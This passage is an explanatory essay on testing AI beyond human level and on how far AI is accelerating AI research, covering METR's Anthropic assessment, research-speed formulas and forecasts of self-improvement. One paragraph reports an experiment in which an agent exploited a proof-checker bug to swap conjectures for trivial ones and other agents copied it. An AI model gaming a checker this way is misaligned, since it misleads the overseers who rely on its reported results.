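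The second part covers the questions that both the system and the examiners get wrong, where the system earns a mark for making the same mistake. If the examiners are right 80% of the time, a system that is also right 80% of the time scores 68%, and a perfect one scores 80%. But a system that copies all the examiners' opinions, including the mistaken ones, scores 100%. If developers train on such scores, they reward a model for imitating the examiners rather than surpassing them.

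Using AI to grade the work doesn't remove the difficulty. For GDPval, OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. The Center for AI Safety found that a model grading freelance work has the same weaknesses as the models that produced it. Exposing one fake 3D design by GPT-5.5 required opening the project and inspecting its geometry, which a model that can't reliably use the software won't do.

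Genewein and colleagues call the lack of good tests above the human level the "Evaluation Problem", and suggest several ways around it. Systems can compete with each other, as chess programs do, so their scores aren't capped at the human level. One system can invent problems for another to solve. Researchers can also measure how well a system compresses data, because describing data more briefly requires finding more of its patterns. Each method has a weakness. For example, competition shows which system is better at the game but not whether the skill is general, and a system that invents problems might choose ones that suit it.

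Automatic checks can also contain mistakes, and capable agents find them. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of agents tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents reported the cheating and tried to alert the organisers. Anyone who looked only at the number of solved problems would have concluded that the group had become better at mathematics.

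Another approach is to have two systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the debating models could read and the judges couldn't. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Spotting the flawed argument may be easier than finding the answer alone. But in this experiment the judges lacked only information, and the debaters could quote the story to supply it. It is less clear that a debate would help a judge who had all the information but couldn't follow the reasoning.

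## Can speed and knowledge be used to build better reasoners?

Speed and knowledge can probably be used to build better reasoners, at least in part. Fast, well-read AI systems already help to develop their successors, and an outside assessment in November 2026 found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The assessment relied heavily on combined test scores, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement was in reasoning. Nobody knows how far this process will go, because research also needs computing power for experiments, and new ideas become harder to find.

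### How research could turn speed into reasoning

If Bostrom is right that any form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, a developer that doesn't know how to build a better reasoner could have thousands of fast AI researchers look for a way. In *recursive self-improvement*, AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, which can then speed up that research further.

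Much of this research follows a cycle. Someone suggests a change to the training method, writes the code, trains one small model with the change and another without it, and compares the two. If the change helps, the developer tries it on larger models. Most successful changes only make training cheaper, but some, such as RLVR, make models better at working through problems. AI systems can help with this work even if they reason no better than people. A fast system can write the code in minutes, many copies can pursue different ideas, and one with wide knowledge may recall a useful trick from a neighbouring field.

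Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, gives the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Google researchers introduced it in 2017, but many people had already seen the value of its central component, attention. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, progress depended on persistence and on connecting known ideas, and models are already good at both.

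This is easier to say in hindsight. In 2015 nobody knew which of the thousands of possible combinations would work, and testing them all would have taken far more chips than anyone had. But Patel makes a good point that an AI company can use a training recipe that works even if nobody can explain it, whereas mathematicians want to understand why something is true.

Researchers can also measure much of their progress automatically, for example by how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in text prediction than better designs did. The data improved mainly through better methods of filtering and generating text, which AI researchers can develop without expertise in other subjects. Better prediction doesn't always mean better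 reasoning, though. DeepSeek's larger model knew much more than its smaller one but was only about as good at reasoning.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests leading AI models, has made the most detailed measurement of how much AI speeds up this research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted free tokens from Anthropic but no payment.

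*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw test scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try the models itself. METR also learned when each model had become available to most employees. These dates matter because a model can help develop its successor before the public hears of it.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale for combining many tests. After October 2025, Anthropic's scores rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

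That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fitted about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic's models had also improved relatively slowly before late 2025, which makes the later progress look faster. Most of the METR team still concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

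METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but were now trying far more ideas. So AI contributed mainly speed. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

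Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. Accepting the 80% figure therefore depends largely on trusting METR's judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's team had not expected a large acceleration, which counts in its favour. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who follows the question closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

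Anthropic told the public in August that AI was not yet doubling the speed of the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Faster coding is not faster progress

The figures that companies and researchers quote for AI's effect on research range from about 2 to 12, partly because they measure different things.

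| What increased at Anthropic | By how much |
|---|---|
| Speed at which staff felt they worked with the best internal model | About 12 times |
| Researchers' effective labour, as estimated by Cotra | About 10 times |
| Code added per engineer per day | 8 times |
| Rate of finding better training methods, as estimated by Cotra | 2 to 3 times |
| Rate of improvement on the capabilities index | 1.9 times |

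In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains how a tenfold gain in labour could only double the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on its *effective compute*, which is the computation used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the training method. Suppose that chips and better methods each used to double effective compute twice a year, for four doublings in total. To double that pace to eight while chips still contribute two, better methods have to contribute six, so researchers must improve them three times as fast.

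Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

research speed = √labour × √experiment compute

With the same number of chips, tripling research speed takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for speedups of two to three times, which take four to nine times as much labour, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Tenfold labour here means that each researcher experiences ten days for every day that passes outside, which is more valuable than hiring nine assistants per researcher.

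This calculation starts from METR's estimate, so it can't confirm that estimate. If the true acceleration was 1.3 times, researchers would need much less than ten times the labour. A few months earlier, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had described even a fourfold gain as very unlikely.

The staff's own figure of 12, which seems to support Cotra, comes from informal polls in which employees voted with emoji. People are also bad at judging how much time AI saves them. METR (2026) reports that participants in an earlier experiment overestimated the effect by 40 percentage points on average. It also reports that many software developers refused to take part in a newer experiment because they didn't want to do any tasks without AI. Those who took part probably gained less from AI than those who refused, so the results would understate its effect.

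Code is easier to count, but more code isn't the same as more research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that the increase still implies researchers became more than twice as productive. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

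### Experiments need chips

Someone has to train models to find out which changes to a training method work, and that takes chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt that is close to Cotra's:

research speed = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If AI makes labour five times as productive and the number of chips stays the same, research goes 2.4 times as fast. If a company also buys five times as much computing power for experiments, research goes five times as fast. Tadepalli argues that a company has a strong incentive to buy that computing power once its researchers have become faster. After allowing for the extra chips, Tadepalli puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50%, whereas METR puts it at 80%.

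METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, whereas Tadepalli is writing about the chips that researchers use for experiments. His argument depends on what Anthropic had reason to buy, and how much it bought isn't public. It also depends partly on how credit is divided between chips and ideas, since the extra chips would have been much less useful without extra ideas to test. But if Tadepalli is right, a developer can't keep accelerating its research with AI labour alone.

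The formula may even overstate the benefit of extra labour. It implies that a thousand times as much labour would make research 45 times as fast on the same chips. But once researchers are choosing the best possible experiments, more thinking may add almost nothing until the next results arrive.

AI can relieve the shortage by reducing the computing time each experiment needs. Anthropic regularly tests new models by asking them to speed up a piece of training code. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Engineers have probably already optimised the company's main training code more thoroughly than the test code, so AI has less room to speed it up. Even so, doubling the speed of real experiments would be as useful as doubling the number of chips.

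*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

### Do ideas run out faster than researchers multiply?

In 2020 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb studied Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. They estimated that keeping up this pace took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in research productivity in farming and medicine.

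These figures can also be used to argue for recursive self-improvement, though they seem to count against it. Between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, research effort doubled about four times while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of the transistor count. If the researchers had been programs running on these chips, each new generation of chips would have given them far more labour than they needed to produce the next.

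Economists who model AI research often call this ratio r. For software, it is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling their efficiency lets those chips do twice as much research. This gives:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

Each doubling takes less time than the one before if r is greater than 1, and more time if r is less than 1, even though AI does all the work. The table shows the time needed for ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold gain in efficiency, if the first takes six months.

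| r | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 27 years |
| 1 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 1.7 years |
| 5 | 1.2 years |

In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research organisation Forethought, estimated that r was about 1.2 for AI software, but considered values from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible. Values in that range could imply either an explosion or a slowdown.

The formula also leaves out the shortage of chips for experiments. With Greenblatt's exponents, doubling the amount of AI labour makes research only 1.46 times as fast, so r has to be above about 1.8 for progress to accelerate. More efficient software can reduce the compute that experiments need, which would bring the threshold back towards 1. But r probably falls over time, because no training method can be infinitely efficient.

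People still do much of the research, and their number grows slowly. Cotra points out that even maintaining Anthropic's doubled pace requires AI to become more and more helpful, because each improvement takes more work than the last.

### Do models learn between releases?

People get better at research by doing it. After a year of failed experiments, for example, a researcher has a sense of which results to trust. But a model with fixed weights keeps only what fits into its notes, so it may acquire deep skills only when developers train a new version, however fast it runs.

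If a model thinks 100 times as fast as a person and its developer replaces it after three months, it can do 25 years' worth of thinking in that time. A person would become an expert in 25 years, but the model would still have about the same skill as on its first day, along with a large collection of notes.

Patel has argued for about a year and a half that this inability to learn makes models less useful at work than their test results suggest. He says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. He still expects superintelligence by 2030, because he thinks AI research is one of the fields where models can improve quickly without learning the way people do, and that this research will then fix the weakness.

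New versions also arrive quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In that time, METR's estimate of the longest software tasks that models could complete about half the time rose from around five hours to around twelve. Developers can train a new version on records of what thousands of copies did, whereas a person can pass on only a little of what they learn.

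The slow-learning argument is strongest for skills that rarely produce a clear result, such as choosing a research direction. A developer can train the next model on 10,000 experiments that succeeded or failed within a day, but can't easily do the same with decisions whose value becomes clear only after two years. Models with fixed weights have proved famous theorems, so a system can achieve a lot between releases, but proofs can be checked quickly, unlike the choice of a research direction.

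### Four forecasts and what they rely on

In November 2026, several well-known forecasters published estimates based largely on how they expected automated research to develop.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers, probably in 2027 | Research at Anthropic is accelerating, and the trend will continue |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 | AI research has many quick, reliable checks |
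| Paul Christiano | Extreme superintelligence could come soon | Better software could speed up its own improvement |
| Ege Erdil | About a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, and full automation around 2040 | Doubts that a fixed number of chips can sustain such a process |

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research is automated in that year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that METR's assessment influenced them more than any other evidence. They calculate that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its previous rate. Three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

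One forecast defines a "Superhuman AI Researcher" as AI so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give it up, even if those humans were the best in the world. Extrapolating recent progress linearly gives an arrival date in the second half of 2027. Extrapolating Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028.

A third method, based on the share of research tasks that AI can do, gives a date of late 2027. Patel reports that Claude led more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The remaining tasks may be harder, so the share could grow more slowly.

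Lifland and colleagues also simulated possible futures and kept only those in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. In these, the median arrival date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The simulation usually assumed that by September 2026, AI had already matched a median researcher's *research taste*, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running and what their results mean. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's tests in October, when GPT-6 Astra mistook failures caused by its own settings for a discovery. If AI's research taste was much worse than assumed, the February date is too early.

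Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated the question with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Both understood a software-only explosion as a feedback loop in which AI makes ever better use of a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. To produce about ten years of progress in six months, the loop would have to continue through many tenfold improvements. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this more than a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%, and expects faster research to remove current weaknesses, such as models' need for huge amounts of training data.

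Erdil said he disagreed with Christiano, an AI safety researcher who appeared in the previous episode, mainly on the same question. Christiano used to be more cautious. In 2023 he told Patel there was about a 15% chance that by 2030 an AI would be able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy, and a 40% chance by 2040.

All four forecasters accept that AI already speeds up AI research. They disagree about whether it can keep doing so if chips and data don't grow too. One year of acceleration at one company can't settle that, partly because the company was able to buy more chips during that year. The forecasts that superintelligence is near also aren't independent, since Patel and the AI Futures Project both rely on METR's assessment.

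### What the trend lines combine

METR's estimate and many of these forecasts use measures that reduce a model's abilities to one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a capability score and each test a difficulty and a slope, and chooses them to fit this equation as closely as possible:

expected result on a test = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

On the index, two models with the same capability have the same expected result on every test, even if one knows more and the other reasons better. A model can raise its score by learning more facts, making fewer careless mistakes or solving problems it couldn't solve before. The index doesn't separate these gains, so even if scores rise twice as fast as before, reasoning may not have improved twice as fast.

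The index also has no natural unit. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130. Nobody can say whether a rise from 130 to 140 is as large an improvement as one from 160 to 170, which is one reason METR's estimate varied so much with its assumptions about task difficulty. Short-term changes are uncertain too. The model's October 2024 version scored 134, with a range of about 130 to 139.

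A combined figure can also accelerate without any of its parts accelerating. Todd shows this in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* with the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. It grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. The total accelerated because Anthropic's share of it grew, without either company needing to grow faster than before. An index could similarly accelerate if its newer tests contain more programming, at which models improve quickly, and fewer tasks that need judgement.

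METR's measurements of task length have the same weakness. For each model, METR estimates how long a human expert would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Understanding AI, this time rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The last figure is very imprecise (its confidence interval is 5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had few tasks that long and models could already do most of them.

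The AI Futures Project's original model used these measurements to predict when AI would automate programming. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had come to prefer estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They said nobody knew what task length would amount to full automation, or whether any finite length would.

Greater reliability alone could explain why a model can complete longer tasks. Suppose a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, counted in human working time. That chance is about 13% if the model completes half of all five-hour tasks, and about 6% if it completes half of all twelve-hour tasks. A model could make that improvement by checking its work more often or knowing the software better, without solving any step it couldn't solve before. METR could learn more about reasoning by recording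 how often a model fails a task because it never finds a necessary idea, even with unlimited attempts and the relevant documentation.
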